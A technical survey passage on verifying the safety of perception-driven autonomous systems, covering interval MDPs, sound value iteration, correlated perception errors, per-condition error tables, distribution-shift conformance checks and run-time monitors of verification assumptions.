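The need for positive lower bounds conflicts with the intervals for unseen errors, which start at zero. PRISM's *Autonomous drone* tutorial avoids zeros by raising every lower bound to at least 0.0001. Whether this is safe depends on where the transition leads. If an unseen error leads towards a collision and has an interval from 0 to 0.0034, the worst case uses 0.0034 with or without the change. For the robot at the crossing, the same change raises the guaranteed probability from 0 to 1 without any new evidence. Over a fixed horizon,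 if each state has one such transition, the change can raise the guaranteed probability by at most 0.0001 per step, or 0.01 over 100 steps, and the analyst can subtract that amount.

Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if none of its intervals starts at zero and ends above it, and unstable otherwise. They study requirements that go beyond safety, such as "the drone returns to its charger again and again". To check such a requirement, a model checker translates it into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the run's progress towards meeting the requirement. Some automata have to guess how the run will continue. Those whose guesses cause no error in an ordinary MDP remain suitable for a stable model, but in an unstable one the adversary can respond to a guess by setting a transition's probability to zero.

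For unstable models, Bahmani and colleagues therefore require automata that can make their choices from the past alone against any adversary. They also recast verification as a game between the robot and the adversary. The usual shortcut is to maximise the probability of reaching states from which success is certain. This fails in one of their examples, where it gives 1/3 although a different strategy succeeds with probability at least 2/3.

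This gives a theory for intervals that start at zero, but the game can be exponentially larger than the original model. The two algorithms that Bahmani and colleagues implemented handle only stable models, and they first checked every benchmark for stability. Their largest drone model had 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions. They argue that models from reinforcement learning are naturally stable because every observed transition has a positive probability. Applying that reasoning to a perception table would mean treating every unobserved error as impossible, which was the weakness of the TaxiNet model.

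Safety over a fixed number of steps doesn't require positive lower bounds. The greedy rule still works when lower bounds are zero, and the induction doesn't depend on a transition existing. *DARSY* accepts intervals that start at zero and has a dedicated solver for this kind of property.

### When can the calculation stop?

For a horizon of N steps, the calculation ends after N iterations, and its only numerical error comes from rounding. The braking car's safety property has no stated time limit, but Cleaveland and colleagues note that the car must stop or collide within a bounded number of steps, so checking that many steps is enough.

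A robot that patrols indefinitely has no such limit. Its safety value is what Vₖ approaches as k grows. The values start at 1 and fall, so stopping early gives too high a probability of safety. When the property is to reach a goal, the values start at 0 and rise, so stopping early gives too low a probability. *DARSY* relies on this to obtain valid lower bounds even when it stops early. An analyst can do the same for a car that must eventually stop or collide, by computing the minimum probability that it stops safely.

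Ordinary value iteration stops when the values change by less than some threshold between rounds, often one millionth. Suppose that at every step a patrolling robot finishes its shift with probability 0.0003, collides with probability 0.0001 and otherwise carries on. The probability that it collides before finishing is 0.0001/0.0004 = 0.25. Starting from zero with a threshold of one millionth, value iteration stops after about 11,500 rounds with an answer of 0.2475. The error is 2,500 times the threshold because the many small changes still to come would have added up to 0.0025.

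Widely used tools have made much larger errors. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes a small MDP for which PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 instead of the correct 0.75. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports a model with 41 states for which PRISM returned about 0.19 and another checker, MRMC, returned 0, when the correct answer was 0.5. If these were collision probabilities, the tools would have understated the risk.

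Discounted problems, in which each step multiplies the weight of later outcomes by a factor γ below 1, have a reliable stopping test. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the error is at most ε once a further round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ). A safety probability has no discount, so γ is 1 and the test would require the values to stop changing altogether.

Haddad and Monmege (2016) developed interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the answer. "Interval" refers to the range between these bounds, and the method also works on models with exact probabilities. One calculation starts from 0 and rises while another starts from 1 and falls. The true value always lies between them, so the algorithm can stop when they are close enough. For the patrolling robot, this takes about 33,000 rounds to reach a precision of one in a million. A group of states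 in which a run can stay forever may hold the upper value at 1, so the algorithm first merges each such group into a single state.

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration often needs fewer rounds. For a Markov chain, let gₖ(s) be the probability of colliding within k steps from state s, and uₖ(s) the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. The ratio

gₖ(s) / (1 − uₖ(s))

is the share of decided runs that ended in a collision. Let m be the smallest value of this ratio over all undecided states and M′ the largest. Then

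gₖ(s) + uₖ(s) m ≤ probability of ever colliding from s ≤ gₖ(s) + uₖ(s) M′.

The patrolling robot has only one undecided state, so m and M′ are equal. After one round both are 0.25, and the two bounds meet at 0.0001 + 0.9996 × 0.25 = 0.25, the exact answer. The gain is usually smaller. Across a large set of benchmarks, the method was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) extends the method to two-player games, which cover the case where a robot chooses its actions and an adversary chooses the probabilities.

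For interval MDPs, Bahmani and colleagues also calculate a lower and an upper value. They multiply the upper value by a factor slightly below 1 in every round so that it cannot get stuck. The upper value may then fall below the true value, but the lower value, which the algorithm returns, remains a valid lower bound on the probability of success. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) gives precision guarantees at any point in the calculation, for intervals and other kinds of uncertainty, without building the full game.

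Rounding can also invalidate a bound, since a computer stores most probabilities only approximately. *DARSY* explicitly excludes floating-point errors from its guarantee. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) provides a machine-checked proof that covers both the algorithm and its floating-point arithmetic.

### What the tools support

PRISM's current manual (version 4.11) lists interval Markov chains and interval MDPs as supported models. Users can write an interval in place of a probability and ask for the worst or best case. Cleaveland and colleagues used this feature in version 4.8.1 for their braking car. According to Peper and colleagues, Storm can also check temporal properties of interval MDPs. Both tools offer interval iteration for ordinary MDPs, and Quatmann and Katoen added sound value iteration to Storm.

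*IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a package for the Julia programming language that runs robust value iteration on ordinary processors or graphics cards. The package handles reachability and discounted rewards, and on the paper's examples it used much less time and memory than existing tools. A tool that supports interval models may still lack a sound stopping test, so for an unbounded property the analyst also needs to check which algorithm the tool runs and when it stops.

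## What if bad conditions make perception errors come in runs?

The proof that carries a bound from the model to the car assumes that the chance of a detection at a given position does not depend on what happened earlier in the run. Fog breaks this assumption. Suppose that a car meets fog on 10% of its trips, and that its detector misses the obstacle in 90% of foggy images and 10% of all others. The average miss rate is

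0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Suppose also that the car crashes if it misses the obstacle five times in a row. A model that treats the five images as independent gives a crash probability of 0.18⁵ = 0.00019. But on any one trip the images are either all foggy or all clear, so the true probability is

0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.1⁵ = 0.059,

about 300 times higher. The model reports a safety probability of 0.9998 when the true figure is 0.941. More data would not help, because 0.18 is the correct average.

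Published models do multiply this way. Badithela and colleagues compute the probability of a path as the product of its one-step probabilities, which come from the confusion matrix. In their example, the car looks at the same object on the pavement at every step. If dark clothing makes a pedestrian hard to recognise in one image, it will probably do so in the next.

### Dependence between frames in the data

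Dependence also affects the intervals that go into the model. The Clopper–Pearson method treats every image as new evidence, but nine successive frames from a foggy trip mostly show the same fog. Suppose that 500 trips contribute nine frames each to a cell, roughly the numbers for a five-metre cell in the CARLA study by Cleaveland and colleagues. With the miss rates above, the correlation between two frames from the same trip is

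ρ = (variance of the miss rate between trips) / (variance of a single outcome) = 0.0576/0.1476 = 0.39.

With m frames per trip, the variance of the observed miss rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames. For nine frames this factor is 4.1, so the 4,500 frames give as much information as about 1,090 independent ones. A 95% interval that assumes independence is therefore about half as wide as it should be and contains the true average in only about two thirds of datasets.

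A simple fix is to keep one randomly chosen frame per trip in each cell. If 18% of the remaining 500 frames are misses, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.22, instead of 0.17 to 0.19 for all 4,500. The trips must also be independent. If all 500 took place on five days, the data sample any condition that lasts all day only five times.

This corrects the interval for the average miss rate, but the model of the run is still wrong. If misses occur independently with probability 0.22 at every step, five in a row have probability 0.0005, which is more than a hundred times too low.

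### When do intervals allow for dependence between steps?

The worst case in an interval MDP may use a different probability at every step, which covers some kinds of dependence between errors. Scarbro and Mangal prefer this to a fixed error table because they want their guarantee to hold for any admissible perception errors at each step. It also means their tool doesn't have to reprocess the whole history every time.

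Letting probabilities vary between steps gives more conservative results. Suppose that harm requires a detection and then a miss in the same cell, and that the detection probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With a fixed detection probability p, this sequence has probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If the detection probability can change between the two steps, the worst case is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

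The induction proof also works for a car whose errors depend on the past, provided that each cell's interval contains p(x | h), the probability of a detection at position x given any possible history h of the run. Replacing p(x) with p(x | h) leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. The fog example shows how wide such an interval must be:

| Misses so far | Probability that the next image is also a miss |
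|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.90 |

Each miss makes it more likely that the car is in fog, which raises the probability of another miss. An interval from 0.15 to 0.22 contains only the probability of the first miss. Its width reflects sampling error rather than the effect of fog, and it shrinks as the data grow.

Measuring the miss rate separately in each condition gives an interval that is wide enough. If errors depend only on the position and the current condition e, then

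p(x | h) = Σ Pr(e | h) pₑ(x),

where the sum runs over the conditions. This is a weighted average, so it lies between the lowest and highest condition-specific rates, however common fog is and however often it comes and goes. In the example, the miss probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The bound is now true but very conservative, because the worst case has fog at every step. Five misses in a row then have probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, ten times the true value.

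### What clustered errors do to a car

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied how much misses cluster. They ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator and replaced its perception with the true positions of other road users. They hid some objects at random, using a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed". The chain has separate settings for the share of time in the missed state and the average length of a run of misses. If the miss rate is 0.18 and a miss follows another miss with probability r, five misses in a row have probability 0.18 × r⁴. This is 0.00019 for independent misses (r = 0.18), 0.011 for r = 0.5 and 0.118 for r = 0.9.

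In the simulation, the car followed another vehicle up to a red light, with at least 30 runs for each setting. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and cars with low detection rates could still avoid collisions if the gaps were short.

Long gaps are not always the most dangerous pattern. In another test, the car detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track of who it was. It then treated the pedestrian as a new obstacle and could not work out a velocity. As the probability of losing track approached one half, the car failed to predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues designed all these errors by hand, so the experiments show how a car responds to clustering but not how strongly a real detector's errors cluster.

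Standard scores for object detectors do not measure the clustering either, because, as *PEM* (2023) points out, they do not account for how long a misdetection lasts. *The missing link* (2021) addresses this gap in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. One hazard in the safety case is a series of errors in locating an oncoming vehicle, which leads to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. Because the detector works on single frames, the argument needs a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the whole series in terms of patterns of single-frame errors. The expression can differ between road conditions, because the condition may change how the errors are related.

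### Remedies and their costs

These are the results of several models for the fog example, where the true probability is 0.059:

| What the model assumes | Probability of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| Average miss rate, independent steps | 0.00019 |
| Miss rate depends on the last three outcomes | 0.058 |
| Fog on 10% of trips | 0.059 |
| Average miss rate, any dependence between steps | at most 0.18 |
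| Fog or clear weather, frequency unknown | at most 0.59 |
| Miss rate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 at each step | at most 0.59 |

Adding fog to the state gives the exact answer, but the analyst needs to know how common fog is and have foggy images for every cell. If 10% of trips are foggy, only one in ten images from randomly chosen trips will be foggy.

Adding recent outcomes to the state requires no weather labels. In a 2021 study of monotonic safety, Cleaveland and colleagues noted that successive YOLO detections are correlated because the weather and the car's position change little between frames. They therefore estimated a separate detection probability for each ten-metre cell and each pattern of the last three outcomes, using 180,500 frames from 500 simulated runs. Two possible outputs give eight patterns, so each cell needs eight probabilities instead of one. For a network with 15 outputs,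 such as TaxiNet in its joint table, the same history would require 3,375 rows per state.

The model also uses only the last three outcomes. In the fog example, after two misses and a detection, it puts the probability of a miss on the next frame at 0.5, although the true probability is 0.9 if the car is in fog. Cleaveland and colleagues found that their model gave a lower safety probability than their simulations did, but they did not test the model without the history, so the benefit of the history is unclear.

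Their controller received a majority vote over the last three outputs, a common way to suppress isolated errors. In the fog example, voting lowers the overall miss rate from 0.18 to 0.122, not to the 0.086 that independent misses would give, because it raises the miss rate in fog from 0.90 to 0.97.

The limit of 0.18 in the table holds for every kind of dependence between errors. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) considers a car that receives repeated distance estimates while it crosses a braking window. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and receiving ten estimates per second gets five estimates in a ten-metre window. According to the paper, successive overestimates are likely to be positively correlated, and such dependence should be assumed unless there are strong arguments against it. The probability that all five estimates fail cannot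 exceed the probability that a particular one fails, which is 0.18 in the fog example. This bound does not improve as the window gets longer.

Finally, the analyst can sample whole runs and count the crashes. Errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. Cleaveland and colleagues did this for 300 runs that started 160 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Twenty ended in a crash, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.10 for the crash probability. In the fog example, fifty runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one crash, and one would be enough to cast serious doubt on the model's figure of 0.00019. But showing that the crash probability is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a crash, and the team has to repeat them whenever it changes the controller or the detector.

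### One table for each condition

Watson and colleagues build a separate perception table for each condition, such as bright or dark. For a condition e, they count the network's outputs on images from that condition, then combine the table with the controller and the dynamics to get a Markov chain with transition matrix Pₑ. A scenario (e, H) means that condition e lasts for H steps, and a mission is a sequence of scenarios.

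Every scenario has a summary C = (A, b), which comes from multiplying the matrix by itself H times:

Pₑᴴ = [ A b ; 0 1 ].

The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that a run starting in s is in s′ after H steps without an error, and b(s) is the probability of an error within those steps. If the row vector x gives the probability of starting in each state, the error probability is x·b. The runs that survive have the distribution

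norm(xA) = xA / (1 − x·b).

Two scenarios in a row have the summary (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂), so the analyst can compute each scenario's summary once and combine the summaries for any mission. For TaxiNet, computing the summaries took about 80 seconds, while using PRISM directly on a single mission of 64 bright scenarios took 482 seconds.

### A bound for any order of conditions

Nobody knows in advance when clouds will cover the sun, so Watson and colleagues also give a rule for unknown sequences. They write {φ} C {ψ} {ε} for the following claim: if the starting distribution x satisfies condition φ, then the error probability x·b is at most ε and the distribution of the surviving runs satisfies ψ. The rule is

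if {φ} Cᵢ {φ} {ε} holds for every scenario C₁, …, Cₘ,

then {φ} (C₁ | … | Cₘ)ᵏ {φ} {1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ},

where the vertical bars mean that any of the scenarios may come next, and k is the number of scenarios in the mission. The proof is by induction. A run survives the first scenario with probability at least 1 − ε. The surviving runs again satisfy φ, so they survive the next scenario with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever scenario it is. After k scenarios, the probability of survival is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ.

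A small case has two cells and two scenarios. The dark rows come from an example by Watson and colleagues, and the bright rows are invented.

| Scenario | From | To cell 1 | To cell 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Cell 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dark | Cell 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Bright | Cell 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Bright | Cell 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Let φ require that the probability of being in cell 1, x₁, is at most 0.5. In the dark, the error probability is 0.1 + 0.1x₁, which is then at most 0.15. Among the surviving runs, the share in cell 1 is

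(0.2 + 0.4x₁) / (0.9 − 0.1x₁),

which is at most 0.47, so φ still holds. In bright light, the error probability is 0.01 and the share in cell 1 is at most 0.455. The rule therefore applies with ε = 0.15, and any three scenarios have an error probability of at most 1 − 0.85³ = 0.386.

For three dark scenarios that start with x₁ = 0.5, the actual error probability is 0.381, close to the bound of 0.386. For one dark scenario followed by two bright ones, the actual probability is 0.167, but the bound is still 0.386 because the rule applies the worst rate to every scenario.

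Watson and colleagues use a looser φ in their own example, allowing up to 0.7 of the probability in either cell, and also give ε = 0.15. That value of ε is too low, because a run that starts in cell 1 with probability 0.7 has an error probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

The search for a suitable φ starts with a chosen value of ε and requires the error probability of the next scenario to be at most ε, whichever scenario it is. The Z3 solver then checks whether the surviving runs still meet this requirement. If they do not, the search continues with a larger ε. In the small case, ε = 0.15 gives exactly the condition x₁ ≤ 0.5.

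### An aircraft in changing light

For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into bright and dark sets. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet estimated its position and heading correctly in 964 bright images and placed it in the centre but heading left in 44. In the dark images, it made that error 621 times and was right 499 times.

Each scenario lasts 20 steps. The table gives the error probability over two scenarios for three kinds of start. Each kind of start must hold with probability at least 0.9, with the worst case assumed for the rest. The pooled column uses a single table for all the images.

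| Start | Bright, bright | Bright, dark | Dark, bright | Dark, dark | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred and straight | 0.030 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.551 | 0.307 |
| Near the centre, any heading | 0.099 | 0.371 | 0.570 | 0.694 | 0.462 |
| Far right, any heading | 0.215 | 0.452 | 0.455 | 0.613 | 0.399 |

For a centred, straight start, the pooled table gives an error probability ten times that of a bright mission and little more than half that of a dark one. The error probability also depends on the order of the conditions. From a start near the centre, it is 0.570 if the dark comes first and 0.371 if the dark comes second, probably because starting in good light gives the controller time to straighten the aircraft.

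The pooled figure estimates the average over many missions better than the fog example would suggest. TaxiNet's accuracies imply that about 57% of the images are dark. If 57% of missions were dark throughout and the others bright, their average error probability would be about 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. Pooling does worse in the fog example because a crash there takes five misses in a row, which almost never happens when misses are scattered. The aircraft can fail after two wrong turns, which even scattered errors often cause over 40 steps.

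For an unknown sequence of bright and dark scenarios, the rule works with ε = 0.306. The bound on the error probability is 0.52 for two scenarios, 0.84 for five and 0.97 for ten, so it is soon almost uninformative. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.10 for ten scenarios.

### A race car on an unknown track

The second case study is a simulated model race car that senses the track walls with a laser scanner. Its conditions are straight, left-turn and right-turn track segments. An error means hitting the edge of the track or taking more than 30 steps to finish a segment. From a good start, the error probability is 0.069 for four right turns, 0.338 for four left turns, and 0.514 for a right turn, two straights and one left turn. The risk of a left turn therefore depends on where it occurs, so the rule has to keep track of the car's state between segments.

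For any mixture of the three kinds of segment, the smallest ε that Watson and colleagues found was 0.74, so the bound is already 0.93 for two segments. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13 and the bound for four segments is 0.43. For straight segments alone, the bound is zero for any number of segments.

That zero holds for the Markov chain but has not been proven for the car, because the tables contain observed frequencies without confidence intervals. An error that never occurred in 1,000 test observations of a state could still have a rate of up to 0.0037. The proof of the rule would also work with intervals if the claim for each scenario held for every table within them.

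### What the separate tables still assume

An expert has to list the conditions, and a condition that never appears in the data gets no table. Each listed condition also needs enough data in every state. Dividing TaxiNet's 11,108 images between two lighting conditions and 15 states leaves an average of 370 images per row. After a correction for all 450 entries, an error that never occurred in 370 images could still have a rate of up to 0.026.

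The rule also lets the light change only between scenarios, so it does not cover a cloud that arrives halfway through the 20 steps. Shorter scenarios would allow more frequent changes but increase k. Watson and colleagues leave gradually changing conditions to future work.

They also assume that the current condition and state fully determine the distribution of the network's estimates, which means errors are independent within each condition. Suppose 5% of obstacles are black, and in clear weather the detector misses black obstacles in 90% of images and other obstacles in about 5.8%. The average clear-weather miss rate is still 0.1, so a clear-weather table gives five misses in a row of the same obstacle a probability of 0.00001. The true probability is 0.03, about 3,000 times higher.

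An analyst can look for such hidden causes by counting how often one miss follows another within a trip. If misses were independent, this would happen 10% of the time at a fixed distance in clear weather, but in this example it happens 44% of the time. The check requires sequences of images from the same approach, which a dataset of separately collected images does not contain.

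## What if the robot is deployed where the data were not collected?

A separate table for each lighting condition helps only with conditions that the team thought of and photographed. A delivery robot tested in one city may later work in another, with different kerbs, street lamps and road paint. A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in which the data were collected and those in which the system runs. Some shifts, but not all, make a perception table wrong.

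### A change in the states or a change in the errors

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish control-based shift from deployment shift. A control-based shift changes how often the system visits each state. Suppose a new controller leaves TaxiNet's aircraft heading right in 60% of images, and straight and left in 20% each. Overall heading accuracy would fall from 70% to 64%, because TaxiNet is worst at recognising right headings. The table would still be correct, since each row describes a single heading. The analyst can combine the table with the new controller and rerun the model checker.

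A deployment shift changes the error rates within a state. If the braking car's detector finds an obstacle 30 metres away in 80% of summer images but only 50% of images taken in snow, the summer entry for 30 metres is wrong in snow under any controller.

A new controller can cause both kinds of shift if the table omits a variable that the controller affects. For example, a table indexed only by distance may be wrong for a faster car because its images have more motion blur. The controller may also change which positions within a cell the car visits most, and therefore the cell's average detection rate. Intervals that cover every position in the cell allow for this, but an interval for the average does not.

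Scarbro and Mangal treat the gap between observed frequencies and true rates as part of deployment shift, and use intervals to guard against it. The intervals protect against sampling error, but they cover a change of surroundings only if the new rates happen to fall inside them. This becomes less likely as the original dataset grows. If a detector succeeds on 80 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87, which includes a new rate of 0.75. With 8,000 successes in 10,000 images, the interval narrows to between 0.792 and 0.808 and no longer includes that rate.

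### Testing the old intervals on new data

Peper and colleagues propose a way to check whether a verified model still fits in a new environment. They build an interval MDP from data collected in an environment E and compute its minimum safety probability. They then collect labelled data in the new environment E′ and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie inside the old intervals. If all the error rates do, the old safety bound also holds in E′, because the proof requires only that the robot's true probabilities lie within the model's intervals.

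The calculation is Bayesian. Each cell starts with a uniform Dirichlet prior over the probabilities of its possible outputs, and the new counts n₁, n₂, … update it. The conformance of cell s is the posterior probability that all its rates lie inside the old intervals Δₛ:

1 − γₛ = Pr[ p ∈ Δₛ ], with p drawn from Dirichlet(1 + n₁, 1 + n₂, …).

This probability has no convenient formula when there are many outputs, so Peper and colleagues estimate it by drawing random vectors from the posterior and calculating the fraction that falls inside the intervals.

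With two outputs, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the old interval for the detection probability in a cell runs from 0.7 to 0.9, and the detector finds the obstacle in 16 of 20 new images. The posterior is then Beta(17, 5). The probability that a Beta(17, 5) variable is below x equals the probability of at least 17 successes in 21 trials that each succeed with probability x. This is 0.948 for x = 0.9 and 0.198 for x = 0.7, so the conformance is

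0.948 − 0.198 = 0.75.

Other results in the same cell would give these values:

| New images | Detections | Posterior | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.20 |
| 20 | 16 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.75 |
| 200 | 160 | Beta(161, 41) | 0.999 |
| 20 | 8 | Beta(9, 13) | 0.002 |
| 20 | 20 | Beta(21, 1) | 0.11 |

With no new images, the conformance is the width of the interval, which comes from the prior. The last row shows that a detector can fail the test because it is too good. Low conformance means the old bound may not apply in the new environment, but the robot may still be safe there.

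A team with labelled images from the new environment could also discard the old intervals and build a new model. In the earlier two-step braking example, both cells had an interval from 0.7 to 0.9, and the guaranteed safety probability was 0.955. If each cell now gets 16 detections in 20 new images, keeping the old model gives a bound of 0.955 with a joint conformance of 0.75² = 0.56. New Clopper–Pearson intervals from the same images give a bound of 0.904 with 95% confidence. Reusing the old model is more attractive when there are enough new data to bring the conformance close to one, but with that much data a new model would also be quite precise.

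### Two meanings of confidence

In the original claim, made with confidence 1 − α, the error rates in E are fixed and the intervals vary from one training dataset to the next. The conformance claim is about fixed intervals and uncertain rates in E′. Its probability, 1 − γ, is a degree of belief about those rates after seeing one new dataset, so it depends on the prior and need not equal the share of repeated trials in which the method would be right.

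Peper and colleagues combine conformance with the verified bound to get a second nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, a run in E′ is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Their theorem defines the outer probability over new datasets, but the proof uses the posterior distribution over models, so it supports only the Bayesian interpretation. The original α does not appear because, if the rates in E′ lie inside the intervals, the bound holds there even if the intervals missed the true rates in E.

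The choice of α still affects the result. A smaller α gives wider intervals, which are more likely to cover a new environment but lower the verified safety probability.

### A waypoint task and a mountain car

In the first study, a simulated agent starts at (0, 0) and must come within two units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. The agent has access to its exact position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position contains artificial random noise, which decreases as the agent gets closer.

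The second study uses the mountain car, which must climb out of a valley and reach the hilltop within 200 steps. One neural network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and another chooses the throttle.

| | Waypoint task | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 576 | 1,008 |
| Samples per cell | 200 | 100 |
| Transitions in the model | about 16,000 | about 23,000 |
| Time to build the model | about 2 minutes | about 5 minutes |
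| Verified probability of success | 0.69 to 0.84, from ten starting points | 0.9991, from two starting points |

The figure for the mountain car is less impressive than it looks because both starting points are already high on the final slope, with the car moving towards the goal at or near its top speed. The car needs only three or four steps to arrive, so the result does not cover the climb out of the valley. Peper and colleagues say that nonlinear systems like this one are hard to verify because the model easily becomes too conservative or too large.

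In both studies, the model allowed all of the real trajectories tested. The Jaccard similarity between the real and modelled transitions out of each state, which is the number of shared transitions divided by the number that occur in either set, was about 0.2. Since the model included the observed behaviour, roughly four in five of its transitions were not observed in the real system.

For the waypoint task, Peper and colleagues tested whether conformance could detect a shift. They collected 1,000 runs in each test environment and took the median conformance over the cells. Four datasets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten environments with a constant offset in the estimated waypoint all scored 0. Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 would have separated the two groups.

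The shifts were large, however. The smallest offset, 2.45 units, exceeded the target's two-unit radius and cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%. The largest, 3 units, cut it to 2.5%. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if the 99% confidence interval for its success rate lay entirely outside the model's range of 0.58 to 1. They left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 units because they could not label those environments conclusively. The experiment therefore shows that the check detects severe shifts, but it does not test moderate ones, which an engineer could more easily overlook. They report no such comparison for the mountain car, so the evidence comes from artificial noise rather than a network's errors.

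The comparison of cell sizes mentioned earlier also included conformance:

| Cell width | Guaranteed success | Median conformance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Reducing the cell width from 0.8 to 0.75 raised the guaranteed probability tenfold for the same agent. The main study also used half-unit cells and α = 0.05, but its bounds were between 0.69 and 0.84, not 0.9998. The noise settings varied between experiments, which may explain the difference. A single verified probability from such a model is hard to interpret without results for neighbouring cell sizes.

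### Does the evidence support the theorem?

The theorem requires the whole new system to lie inside the model, so the rates must fit the model in every cell. Peper and colleagues describe the theorem as a guarantee for their most conservative method, which would use the lowest conformance among the cells. In the experiments they use the median instead, because cells with little new data have low conformance even when nothing has changed.

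Median conformance can stay almost the same after a dangerous shift. Suppose low winter sun blinds the car's detector only within 20 metres of the obstacle, which affects 40 of 400 cells. Conformance drops to zero in those cells, which may be the ones where the car has to brake, but the median over all 400 hardly moves.

The theorem requires every cell to fit, and even the minimum conformance overstates the probability of that. The method updates each cell separately, so the probability that all cells fit is the product of their conformances. If each of 576 cells had a conformance of 0.999, the product would be only 0.56. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating future checks on the states that most affect the verified probability, which would reduce the number of cells that have to fit.

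The posterior also treats every new image as independent evidence. Successive frames from one run are usually not independent, so the posterior is too narrow and the conformance tends to be too close to 0 or 1.

The original confidence claim has a similar gap because the algorithm does not correct α for the number of cells. With α = 0.05 and 576 cells, an average of about 29 cells could have at least one wrong interval. Clopper–Pearson intervals usually have a lower error rate than stated, but the proof can't rely on that. Correcting for the whole table would make a typical interval about 60% wider for the mountain car, which has 1,008 cells and 11 ranges of estimation error.

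The third gap is that the next cells are calculated only from the corners, which can miss a real successor. The corners capture the extremes if the next state always rises, or always falls, as any one variable increases. A neural controller can break this condition, for example by applying full throttle to the right at both ends of a range of estimates and to the left in the middle.

### Checking assumptions while the robot runs

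A conformance test before deployment cannot show that the environment will stay the same afterwards. Run-time monitoring checks for changes during operation, when the robot usually has no labels to compare its estimates with.

Many shift detectors compare the robot's recent inputs with its training data. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) points out that such methods track a single distribution, whereas a verified model can predict very different next states from one step to the next. A detector that pools all images could raise an alarm because a new controller visits different states, even though a per-state table would still be valid. It could also miss a change that affects only a few rare and dangerous states.

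Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, monitor the proof's assumptions instead. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions, such as "the car started in the verified region" and "its motion follows the model". They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it on recorded runs so that an assumption given a probability of 0.9 holds about 90% of the time. Finally, they combine the probabilities, for example by multiplying 0.9 and 0.8 to get 0.72 when safety requires both assumptions.

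The verification proves that every run is safe if the assumptions hold. The probability of safety is therefore at least the probability that the assumptions hold, so a monitor that does not overstate the probability of the assumptions cannot overstate the probability of safety. But the errors of individual monitors add up. If each of two monitors may be wrong by up to 0.05, a combined value of 0.9 guarantees a probability of only 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.

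That bound also requires the assumptions to be independent of each other, given the combined value. When two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause of failure makes the product of their probabilities too low, which is safe. With redundant sensors, only one has to work, so a shared cause of failure makes the estimate too high. If each sensor works with probability 0.9, independence gives a 0.99 probability that at least one works, but the true probability is 0.9 if the two always fail together, for example in fog.

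Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on 2,002 runs of a mountain car and 194 runs of a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The assumptions failed when, for example, the hill was steeper than the model allowed or one of the underwater vehicle's fins got stuck. A violation was a strong warning of failure, since the mountain car then succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

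The researchers measured how well the monitors predicted safety by the probability that a randomly chosen safe case scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would give 0.5. For the mountain car, this probability was 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors and 0.78 for their product. For the underwater vehicle, it was 0.80 and 0.66 separately and 0.82 together.

On both systems, the product still overstated the probability of safety by about 0.18 in its worst range of values. A more cautious calibration removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but not for the mountain car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors to give early warnings rather than to make the final decision about safety.

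Neither system used a camera. One of the two monitors in each study checks whether recent observations fit the model of motion and measurement, and some perception shifts would be hard for this kind of monitor to detect. In the waypoint task, for example, a constant offset would make the waypoint appear fixed in the wrong place. Successive estimates would agree with one another and with the agent's motion, so a consistency check alone would not detect the offset.

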